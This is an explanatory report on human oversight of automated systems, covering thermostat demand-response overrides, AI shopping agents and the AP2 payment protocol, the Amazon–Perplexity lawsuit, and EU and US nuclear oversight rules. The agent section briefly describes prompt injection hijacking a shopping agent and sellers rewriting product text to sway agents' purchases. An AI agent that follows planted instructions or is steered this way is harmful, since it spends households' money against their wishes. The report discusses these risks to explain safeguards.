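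Colorado had another day of extreme heat and high demand on August 7, 2025. The Colorado General Assembly also mentions a power plant outage that month. Xcel Energy (2025) publicly asked customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher from 3 to 10 p.m. That is about the temperature it had imposed on Talarico. The appeal does not show whether Xcel also adjusted thermostats that day.

BGE, which serves the Baltimore area, warns customers that they may be unable to override thermostat adjustments during an emergency event. Seattle City Light promises in its *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ* never to override a customer's decision to opt out.

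### When the household has to act

A utility could leave control with households and pay them to reduce their own electricity use. In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) worked with a large Canadian utility from February 2022 to June 2023 to test how much less electricity this would save than utility control. The households owned their homes, did not live in flats, and had electric heating, an electric water heater or a car charger.

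Each event lasted three hours, in the morning or evening, and households received notice 21 hours before it and again 2 hours before. They usually earned 1 Canadian dollar for cutting their use by 10 percent, 2 dollars for 30 percent and 3 dollars for 50 percent. On some evenings the top reward was 6 dollars.

The researchers randomly assigned households to three programmes and gave each household its own random schedule of events. Utilities normally call events on days of extreme weather, when everyone's electricity use is unusual. With random schedules, one home could have an event while a similar home nearby did not, so the researchers could separate the effect of the event from that of the weather. In simplified form, their model is:

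ln(electricity use) = β × event + usual level for the household + usual level for that hour + effect of the weather

Here "event" is 1 during an event and 0 otherwise, and ln is the natural logarithm. The percentage change in use is 100 × (e^β − 1). For the automated group, β was −0.305, which means use fell by 26.3 percent during events.

| Programme | What happened during an event | Share of invited households that joined | Average reduction in use |
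|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | The utility turned devices down unless the household pressed a button in the app | 42% | 26.3% |
| App-based | The household could turn the same devices down by phone | 48% | 4.8% |
| Manual | The household had to turn devices down by hand | 59% | 5.3% |

The automated group cut its use about five times as much as the others. Neither phone control of the devices nor the higher reward made a clear difference.

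Fewer households accepted the automated programme, partly because an electrician had to install equipment, so those who joined may have been keener. But even if the households that did not join would have saved nothing, the average reduction per invited household would be 0.42 × 26.3, or about 11 percent, still well above the 2 percent for the app-based programme and 3 percent for the manual one.

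Most of the difference came from people who did nothing. On event days when nobody opened the app, automated homes cut their use by roughly 22 percent and other homes by about 2 percent. But doing nothing is weak evidence that a household agreed with the event. If opening an app was too much trouble for most people who could earn a few dollars by doing so, it may also have been too much trouble for someone who was slightly cold and wanted to keep the heating on.

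The experiment took place on ordinary weekdays and mainly involved heating, hot water and car charging, so it cannot show how many people would refuse an event during a Colorado heat wave. The automated homes used much more power immediately after each event, as heaters and chargers came back on. Bailey and colleagues mention that a utility could stagger the end of an event to avoid a new peak.

### How often people override

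Sarran, Gunay and colleagues (2021), in *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events*, analysed 6,389 thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019. The average event began at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours, and the overall override rate was 12.9 percent. Utilities lost a similar share of the planned reduction in demand. If 1,000 homes were each supposed to cut their demand by 1 kilowatt, for example, the total reduction would be roughly 870 kilowatts. The exact loss depends on when people override, because someone who does so in the last ten minutes has already provided most of the reduction.

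Other figures are much higher. Méndez, Meier and colleagues, in *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How*, cite earlier research in which overrides eliminated nearly half of the potential reduction. That research found that the size of the temperature change helped predict when people overrode it, so utilities that ask for larger changes may lose more of the reduction.

In Guidehouse's surveys after Xcel events, 20 percent of all respondents said they had opted out, compared with 44 percent of those who knew about the event. If everyone who opted out knew about it, only about 45 percent of respondents were aware of the event. A low override rate can therefore mean that people were comfortable or that they didn't know an event was happening. Better notice would give customers more authority in practice, but it might also make the utility's reduction in demand smaller.

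The people who override are fairly predictable. Sarran and colleagues found that the best predictor was how often someone normally changed the thermostat, and *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022) found that past overrides also helped predict future ones. Sarran and colleagues suggest that utilities could use such data to design events for individual households. This could spare people who dislike the heat, but a model designed only to minimize overrides would assign more events to people who never override, some of whom may not know how to use the thermostat.

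### Automation that households control

A household can also let its thermostat respond to electricity prices without giving the utility control. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) studies a feature that the manufacturer Ecobee offered to customers in Ontario in 2019. The feature cools the home while electricity is cheap and raises the setpoint by 1 to 4°F when electricity is expensive. Users choose a strength from 1 to 5, where 1 turns price-based adjustment off. The default is 4.

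Ecobee encouraged a randomly chosen group of customers to sign up. In households that activated the feature, the feature cut the air conditioner's running time between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. by about 44 minutes, or 88 percent. Each household saved only 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day.

The researchers measured discomfort as the gap between the actual and preferred temperatures, counting only hours when a sensor detected someone moving. An hour at 74°F for a person who prefers 72°F counts as 2 degrees, while an hour in an empty home counts as zero. The feature increased average discomfort by 0.20 to 0.25 degrees. About two-thirds of households had no increase, mostly because they were out during the day, which would put the average increase for the remaining third at around 0.6 to 0.75 degrees.

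People overrode their thermostats on about 5 percent of summer days, and on slightly more than 6 percent of days above 80°F. These figures include households without the automation and overrides of people's own schedules, so they do not measure how often people rejected the automation. More than three-quarters of the households overrode their thermostat at least once. Blonz and colleagues conclude that overrides did little to reduce the overall savings, and they found no sign that people later switched the automation off.

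An experiment in California had a less encouraging result. *Smart Tech, Dumb Humans*, a working draft by Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2021), describes a study of nearly 1,400 customers of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. About half, chosen at random, were offered a free Honeywell smart thermostat, and installers fitted one in 73 percent of those homes. Manufacturers and their consultants had claimed energy savings of 10 to 23 percent. Over 18 months, the researchers found no significant effect on electricity or gas use. With 95 percent confidence, they could rule out savings above 4.3 percent for electricity and 2.9 percent for gas.

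The thermostats' records suggest that this happened because users often programmed efficient schedules but then overrode them with settings that used more energy. Some households that used the energy-saving features intensively did save energy. This explanation is less certain than the overall result, because the researchers assigned the thermostats at random but could not assign people's habits. A household that rarely overrides its thermostat may differ from others in many ways.

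The two experiments' results are compatible. In Ontario, the thermostat raised the temperature during expensive hours, and households had a small financial reason to leave it alone. In California, people set their own schedules and, as Blonz and colleagues point out, paid the same price for electricity at all hours. The California overrides also weren't refusals of a utility's request, so they cannot show how much a utility would gain from a lockout.

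### Consent once or at every event

The case for consent in advance is that households rarely act when they have to decide each time. The Canadian results suggest that utilities would lose most of the reduction in demand if they needed new consent before every event. Too little reduction could lead to a blackout, which would cut off air conditioning for everyone, including people who never joined a programme.

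However, a utility can ask for consent in advance and still let people refuse each event. The automated group in Canada cut its use by 26.3 percent even with an override button. A lockout adds only the reduction that overrides would have undone. Xcel forecast about 32 megawatts of reduction from residential demand response in 2022, a figure that may cover more than AC Rewards. If overrides undid 12.9 percent of that, a lockout would save about 4 megawatts, and if they undid half, it would save 16. Comanche 3, by comparison, can generate 750 megawatts. A few megawatts can still matter when the grid is at its limit, but they are a modest gain for taking the override away from every participant.

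Letting a home get hotter is most dangerous for people at medical risk. A customer who joins in April may by August be pregnant, recovering from surgery or taking a drug that makes heat dangerous. An override lets the customer respond to changes like these, which they may not have foreseen when they consented. But it is little help to someone who is asleep, has dementia or does not notice the room getting hotter. These people need an automatic safeguard, such as ending the utility's adjustment when the home reaches a temperature the household chose when it joined.

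Xcel could also exempt people with medical needs from any lockout. If 2 percent of the 22,190 participants qualified, exempting their 444 homes would shrink the reduction in demand by about 0.7 megawatts, at 1.5 kilowatts per home. Xcel already promises customers who depend on electricity for medical reasons 72 hours' notice of planned power cuts during extreme wildfire conditions (Denver7, 2026). A sudden plant failure leaves no time for such notice, so the company would need to list the exempt homes beforehand.

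Tenants and other residents may never have consented. Google's agreement requires whoever accepts it to hold the utility account, so a landlord who pays the electricity bill can enrol the flat's thermostat and collect the credit while the tenant has to live with the heat. Talarico was in a similar position in his partner's home. During an ordinary event, anyone in the room can change the temperature. That override is the only control people who did not sign the agreement have, and a lockout removes it.

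Little research covers renters and lower-income homeowners. The Canadian experiment excluded tenants and people living in flats, and Guidehouse recommended that Xcel interview renters and lower-income homeowners because it knew too little about them.

Utilities could at least ask for consent to ordinary and emergency adjustments separately on their sign-up forms. Colorado Springs Utilities asks applicants in a single question whether they will allow small adjustments on days of high demand "or in the event of a system emergency". With two questions, a household could accept ordinary adjustments and refuse emergency ones. If the utility also stated in the emergency question that it might disable the override, and offered a separate payment for accepting, it would learn how many customers agree to a lockout and for what payment.

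## AI agents that buy and pay for a household

A household can consent to purchases in advance by telling an AI agent what to buy and how much it may spend. The agent compares products, picks one and, in some arrangements, pays without asking again. Google and its partners have designed a way to record what the household approved, but by the time anyone approves a purchase, the agent has usually ruled out most of the alternatives.

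### Replacing a washing machine

In this invented example, a family's washing machine breaks down and the mother tells an agent to "replace the washing machine for under 600 dollars". She doesn't mention that the space under the counter is 24 inches wide, or say whether the 600 dollars include delivery. The agent searches three shops and chooses a machine for $549 plus $30 for delivery. The next steps depend on whether she is there when it's time to pay.

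| Step | Mother present at payment | Mother absent at payment |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | She gives the instruction | She gives the instruction and approves conditions that the agent has written down |
| Searching and ranking | The agent chooses which machines to consider | The agent chooses which machines to consider |
| Picking a machine | The agent recommends one | The agent chooses one |
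| Confirming | She sees the machine, the shop and the total, and accepts or refuses | Software at the shop and the payment companies checks the order against her conditions |
| Paying | The payment goes through after she approves | The payment goes through if the order meets the conditions |

When the mother is present, the agent works in advisory mode and she approves each action, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation. When she is absent, it acts by itself within operating limits she has approved. In both cases, the agent decides which machines to show her and which to leave out. She would have more control over the choice if she asked for five machines and the reasons for each.

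### How mandates record her approval

Online payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent does it, the shop cannot tell whether the customer wanted the item, and the card company cannot tell whether she authorized the payment. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to address this. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for secure logins, is taking over development of AP2.

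AP2 relies on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for a text, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If somebody changes the text afterwards, the check fails.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls the signed approvals mandates. A checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy these goods, while a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. With the mother present, the purchase goes as follows:

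1. The shop puts together the order and signs it, which commits the shop to the machine and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without an LLM.
3. The mother reads the order there and approves it, for example with her fingerprint. This signs both mandates.
4. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this order.
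5. The shop checks the checkout mandate against its order and takes the payment.

Both mandates contain a hash of the order, a short code that would change if anyone altered the machine or the price, so the agent cannot show her a total of $579 and then use her approval to pay $679.

If the shopper wants to leave before the order is finished, she signs "open" mandates, which set conditions for the purchase. These can limit the products, shops, payment card, dates and total amount. For repeat purchases, they can also limit the frequency and overall budget. The agent later signs the finished order with its own key and submits it with her open mandates. If a machine costs $579 and delivery adds $49, the $628 total exceeds her limit and the payment companies must refuse it.

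AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to tell the user what it thinks she wants before she leaves it to shop. A shop that is unsure, perhaps because the request names no particular product, can ask her to come back and confirm. The specification also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandates in the documentation last an hour, but another example, buying shoes once they cost less than $100, could take weeks, leaving the agent with authority to spend long after the user had stopped thinking about the shoes.

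Many descriptions still use the names from AP2's first version. PayPal, for example, uses "cart mandate" for a purchase made with a person present and "intent mandate" for one made with no person present.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever controls the key approved a particular text. It does not prove that the mother read the text or that the text matches what she wanted. People who approve many such requests may stop reading them.

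The second problem is harder to solve because the agent drafts the mandates. AP2 does not specify how the agent works out what a person wants. Its standard condition for products is a list of specific items, so the agent might turn "a washing machine" into six named models, all 27 inches wide. To catch this in advance, the mother would have to check six models, which is more work than checking one finished order. If the mandate had a price limit and a list of shops but no list of products, a $550 tumble dryer would satisfy it.

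Software can misapply even a clear limit. The documentation defines the maximum price in whole cents, so $600 is 60000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If the agent and the payment company used different units, their limits would differ by a factor of 100, and the signature would still be valid.

AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key, instead of the customer's, after she consents on the company's screen. This signature shows that the company vouches for her consent. If she later denies having consented, the main evidence against her will have come from the company.

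AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page contains instructions that take over an LLM. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent could still buy the worst machine on the list for $599, but the conditions would stop it from sending $5,000 to a stranger.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show what each party approved. AP2 leaves others to decide who should pay. That is sensible for a technical standard, but a family with perfect records may still not get a refund.

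### How the ranking settles the choice

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how agents choose between products. Their mock online shop, based on Amazon listings in eight categories, including washing machines, displayed eight products in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and had to buy one product for a typical person with no particular requirements.

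The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the products and randomly varied the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored". Because chance decided where each product appeared, they could separate the effect of its position from that of its quality. They then fitted a model that gives each product a score, U, and calculates the chance that the agent picks it:

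chance of picking a product = e^U / (sum of e^U for all eight products)

For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, being in the top row added 1.045 to a product's score and being in the first column added 1.122. With eight identical products, these estimates give the one at the top left a 37 percent chance of being picked and the one at the bottom right 4 percent, compared with 12.5 percent each if position had no effect. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was also more likely to pick products in the top row, but in the middle columns rather than the first. It would pick the top-left product 11 percent of the time and the one to its right 27 percent.

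The family loses nothing if the products are identical, but the agents also missed better offers. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it in about 9 percent of trials. When one product's rating was 0.1 higher, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it in about 15 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in about 29 percent.

The newest models in the study almost always followed a stated budget, colour or brand. But an agent could stay within the family's budget and still pick a machine partly because of its position on the page. Telling the agent to ignore position made no significant difference. Sellers could also influence the agents. When the researchers had another AI rewrite a product's description once, the product's share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments.

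These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may choose better or just have different biases. An update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, switched its bias from the bottom row to the top. The agents could not open product pages, although a shopping agent normally would. The experiment had no human shoppers, so it cannot show whether people would have chosen better from the same page.

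Asking a person to confirm a purchase may be a weak check on the agent's choice. If the agent presents only one machine, the mother can refuse it because it is too wide, but she cannot see that a similar one two places down the ranking cost less. She would have to see the rejected machines to judge the ranking.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

The agents in the experiment were also less likely to pick products labelled "Sponsored", which is a problem for shops that sell advertising. The AI company Perplexity has a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity, and Perplexity says the threat to advertising is the reason.

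Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the shop, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would let Amazon block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

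The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering customers' private accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents that can't see Amazon's advertising, and claimed that internet users have a right to choose their own AI.

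The first judge sided with Amazon and, on March 9, 2026, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she found Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had refused it, regardless of what users had permitted. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) adds that she relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case about a company that kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook told it to stop.

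The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the ban during the appeal and overturned it on August 4. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the facts before the court, users accessed Amazon through their own computers, so Perplexity probably had not broken the law. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that interpretation.

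Amazon then asked for review by a larger panel of judges, arguing that the first panel had applied the wrong standard, as Mealey's reports in *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

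The ruling concerns only whether Perplexity itself "accessed" Amazon's computers, so it gives users less than Perplexity's slogan about choice suggests. The case continues in the lower court. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. A family's permission may therefore protect the agent's maker from a hacking claim even if the family breaks Amazon's terms.

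In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now pursue users directly. He sees a conflict because websites need to be able to shut out hostile programs, but they also tend to claim more control than they need, and ordinary people cannot check whether they are allowed to visit each site.

### Who pays for the wrong machine

If the agent is the family's tool, it seems natural that the family should answer for what it buys. The Ninth Circuit did not decide this question, but US contract law supports the same conclusion. Under the federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, a contract made by a program can be valid as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. The mother chose the agent and gave it the task, so a shop would have a strong case that the order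 was hers.

Nearly every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets a person undo a mistake made while dealing with somebody else's program if that program offered no chance to correct it. That rule is little help when the family's own agent misread the instruction. US law gives no general right to return goods bought online, so if the machine is too wide, the family mostly depends on the shop's returns policy.

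Payment law mainly protects customers against payments they did not authorise. Federal law limits a customer's loss from unauthorised credit card payments to $50. With a debit card, if she gives someone the means to pay and that person spends more than she allowed, she bears the loss until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Regulators wrote that rule with relatives and colleagues in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to an AI agent.

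A signed limit could help her. If the agent paid $900 despite a mandate for $600, she could show that she never authorised the amount and that the payment company should have refused it. But if the agent paid $579 for a machine that doesn't fit, the mandate would be evidence against her.

A British or European family is better protected against this mistake because it can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The shop refunds the price and standard delivery, but the family may have to pay for the return. If returning a £480 machine costs £40, the family loses £40. The shop can also reduce the refund if the family has used the machine for a week's laundry.

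The family also has rights against a shop whose agent misleads them. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance called *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. A business is responsible for its agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. The CMA warns of fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover and possible compensation for customers. If the shop's chatbot wrongly promises that the machine is 24 inches wide, the shop cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software supplier.

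The guidance covers businesses that use agents, so it does not make the shop responsible for a mistake by the family's own agent. The agent's provider may be responsible if it misled the family about what the agent could do, but the family would find it harder to bring a claim if the agent chose poorly among accurately described machines.

Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* lists cancellation rights and mandatory disclosures among the areas where agents could lead to breaches of the law. If a British or European shop fails to tell a customer about her right to cancel, she has up to 12 more months to use it. But the rules assume that the customer reads what the shop sends, and it is unclear whether a message that only her agent received counts as telling her.

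## Laws that require human oversight of machines

Consumer law mostly determines who pays after an AI agent buys the wrong product. Some safety laws apply before a machine is used and require that people be able to understand and stop it. The EU's AI Act has detailed rules of this kind, which start to apply in December 2027. They cover few laboratories, farms or homes, and in 2026 the EU moved AI in machinery to a separate law. American nuclear law takes an older approach and allows only licensed people to operate a reactor's controls.

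### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to put in place, or do both.

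The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. It lists five things overseers must be able to do. The examples in the table come from an invented waterworks where an AI sets the chlorine dose. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive and too much is harmful, so the system would probably count as high-risk.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | At the waterworks |
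|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Know that the AI has never seen data from a flood |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Check the dose even though it has been right for a year |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know whether "0.5" is a dose or a level of confidence |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Enter a higher dose by hand after heavy rain |
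| (e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Press stop and have the pumps hold a safe dose, because no chlorine at all would be dangerous |

Point (b) mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law. It defines the bias as relying on a system's output automatically or too much, and is aimed particularly at systems that give people information or recommendations. It leaves out the other half of the problem, overlooking a fault that the system did not flag, although point (a) partly covers this. The duty is also modest, because a provider only has to enable people to stay aware of the bias. A provider could argue that a page in the manual does so, but an operator who has read that page can still approve a wrong dose.

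A person with effective authority needs knowledge, competence, time and a working control they are free to use. Points (a) and (c) deal with knowledge, and (d) and (e) with the control. None of the five points covers time. If the AI changed the dose every ten seconds, nobody could judge each change. An inspector who objected would have to rely on the word "effectively" or on the general rule that oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy.

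Legislators intended human oversight to work alongside other requirements, not to make a bad system safe by itself. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight under Article 14 is meant particularly for risks that remain after a provider has met them.

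The law also sets the number of overseers for one use of AI: identifying people at a distance, for example from camera images. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each wrongly accepts one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in a hundred. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the real gain is smaller. EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities from this rule.

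### What the organisation using the system must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. If the night operator at the waterworks has to wake a manager before overriding the AI, the company has arguably not given her the necessary authority.

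The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system endangers people even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system at work.

Article 26 does not require an examination or a set number of hours of practice, and it does not limit how many systems one person may watch. The company decides how to organise the oversight measures. Companies, not the night operator, pay the fines for breaking either article, which can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

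In 2026 the EU loosened a related duty that applies to all AI systems. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Article 26 did not change.

### The new dates

Neither article applies yet. Most high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on July 27.

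Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act apply from December 2, 2027 to uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as recruitment or the safety of the water supply. They apply from August 2, 2028 to AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to, such as a lift.

Some systems will be exempt for much longer. If a provider has lawfully sold a single unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A private water company could therefore buy an AI in 2031 that nobody is obliged to oversee, because the model first went on sale in November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

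### Machinery gets its own rules

Under the original AI Act, Article 14 would have applied directly to AI that protects people from a machine. The final Omnibus moved machinery to a group of products governed mainly by their own laws. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports that this amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the Machinery Regulation is now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

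The European Commission must add requirements that reflect Article 14 to that regulation by August 2, 2028. The Omnibus does not require it to do the same for Article 26. A manufacturer will therefore have to make a robot that people can oversee, but the factory that buys it may have no equivalent duty to give the overseer authority. Older EU law on work equipment partly fills this gap by requiring employers to train workers who use machines.

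The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from January 20, 2027, and includes rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this term covers a model that stopped learning before it was sold. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves. According to a summary by the European Parliament, an outside body must assess a learning system that performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when somebody comes near.

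The regulation also prohibits an autonomous machine from acting outside its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Its emergency stop must generally work in every mode, but it may only back up other protection, not replace it.

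Two of the design rules address problems that Bainbridge described. Manufacturers should avoid jobs that require lengthy concentration on monitoring, and where relevant, an autonomous machine should communicate what it is about to do and why. A factory could satisfy the monitoring rule with an alarm that calls the operator over, but would probably not satisfy it by having a person watch a robot for eight hours. Article 14 has no equivalent of the monitoring rule.

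The regulation allows remote supervision of self-driving machines. The machine must warn the supervisor of dangerous situations and must not run while the supervisory function is off. California, by contrast, requires the operator of a driverless farm machine to stay within 10 feet of its controls.

If an autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour relies on software for safety, it must be able to record the data behind its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Manufacturers have to supply these records only when a national authority requests them in order to check that the machine meets the rules. The rule does not give a worker blamed for an accident the right to see the data, which might show that the machine gave no warning.

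### Which systems the oversight duty reaches

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that needs a third-party safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product.

The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". An AI used solely for convenience, automation or better performance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

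| System | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI made only for research | No | The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development |
| Crop chatbot | Normally no | Farming advice is not on the list of high-risk uses |
| Driverless tractor | No | Tractors have their own EU law |
| Safety component in a plant | Sometimes | It depends on the equipment and on what happens if the AI fails |
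| Home thermostat | Normally no | It controls comfort and energy use |

An AI that chooses a laboratory's next experiment needs no human overseer if research is its only purpose. The laboratory's robots may still need a stop button, because the Machinery Regulation exempts research machinery only if it was specially designed for temporary use in laboratories. If the developer sold the same AI to run a factory, the AI would lose its research exemption.

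Under rules in the EU's AI Act that took effect in August 2026, the provider of a crop chatbot must make sure farmers know they are dealing with an AI. The Act does not require anyone to check the advice before a farmer acts on it, and it has no equivalent of California's requirement that a licensed adviser sign a pesticide recommendation.

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation both leave driverless tractors to the EU's tractor law, although the Machinery Regulation covers a sprayer mounted on one. When the Commission writes new technical rules for tractors, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, so a form of Article 14 could apply to tractors later. A small vineyard robot would probably count as machinery, because the tractor law covers vehicles built mainly to pull and able to reach at least 6 kilometres an hour.

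Chemical plants are the hardest case. Suppose a European company copied the AI that runs the distillation column in Japan. Its purpose is to optimise the process by keeping the product pure and saving steam. But if a wrong valve setting could burst the column, the AI's failure would endanger people, so it would count as a safety component. The owner might reply that relief valves and interlocks would prevent the burst, so whether the AI counts as a safety component depends partly on how good the plant's other protection is.

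Even then, Article 14 would apply only if the AI were part of a product that needs outside assessment, as some pressure equipment does. Software that a plant's owner adds to the control room may not be part of any such product, and chemical production is not on the list of high-risk uses. An AI could therefore control a dangerous process without either article applying.

A home thermostat is outside the rules because it normally has no safety function, and a third-party check of its radio alone does not make it high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, also includes a clause exempting people from deployer duties when they use AI for purely personal activities.

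An electricity company that used AI as a safety component of the grid would have to assign overseers, but they would be its own staff. Article 14 would not give an override to a household that could not undo a change to its thermostat, as happened in Colorado, because the article gives control only to the people who oversee the system.

### Licensed operators at nuclear reactors

US nuclear law is much more specific about who must do the overseeing. Only operators licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may manipulate a reactor's controls, meaning equipment that directly affects its power or the rate of the nuclear reaction. Trainees may do so only in the presence and under the direction of a licensed operator. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and must know of and consent to the use of any other equipment that could affect its power.

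The NRC also tests operators' competence, which Article 26 leaves to the deployer. Operators pass a written examination and an operating test to get the licence, then take an operating test every year. To keep the licence active, they must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter. These rules address Bainbridge's worry about fading skills, though a shift spent watching a steady reactor gives little practice in handling a fault.

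In an emergency, a senior operator may approve an action that breaks the conditions of the plant's licence if it is immediately needed to protect the public and no permitted action would do as well. This authority is wider than an override because it lets a person go beyond the licence's usual limits.

The law does not require a person to approve every action. Automatic systems shut a reactor down within seconds when a reading reaches a dangerous level, as Bainbridge recommended for failures that happen too fast for people to handle. The licensing rule was written to keep unqualified people away from the controls, so it is not obvious how the rule applies when an AI decides where the control rods should go.

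In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the NRC sketched levels of autonomy that could help to answer this. Level 0 means no AI.

- Level 1, insight: the AI assists a person who decides.
- Level 2, collaboration: the AI makes recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out.
- Level 3, operation: the AI decides and acts while a person supervises.
- Level 4, full autonomy: the AI runs the process without relying on people.

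At level 2 the AI advises the operator, and at level 3 it acts under the operator's supervision. The NRC calls the levels notional and expects to examine AI more closely when it depends less on people. None of the levels gives a plant permission to use AI.

Developers of advanced reactors want different rules because some of their designs are meant to stay safe without any action by an operator. In October 2024 the NRC proposed Part 53, a new set of regulations for advanced reactors. For the designs that depend least on people, the company would train and qualify operators under a general licence, instead of the NRC licensing each one. The proposal would also let a reactor follow changes in electricity demand automatically. An operator or an automatic system would have to be able to refuse an unsafe demand immediately, so the right to refuse would no longer have to belong to a person.

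These terms come from the 2024 proposal and are not a reliable guide to the rules a new reactor will face. In May 2025 an executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole, with final rules due by November 2026.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks many oversight rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, published in 2022, he examined 41 policies on software that helps governments make decisions, such as whom to release before trial. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies require.

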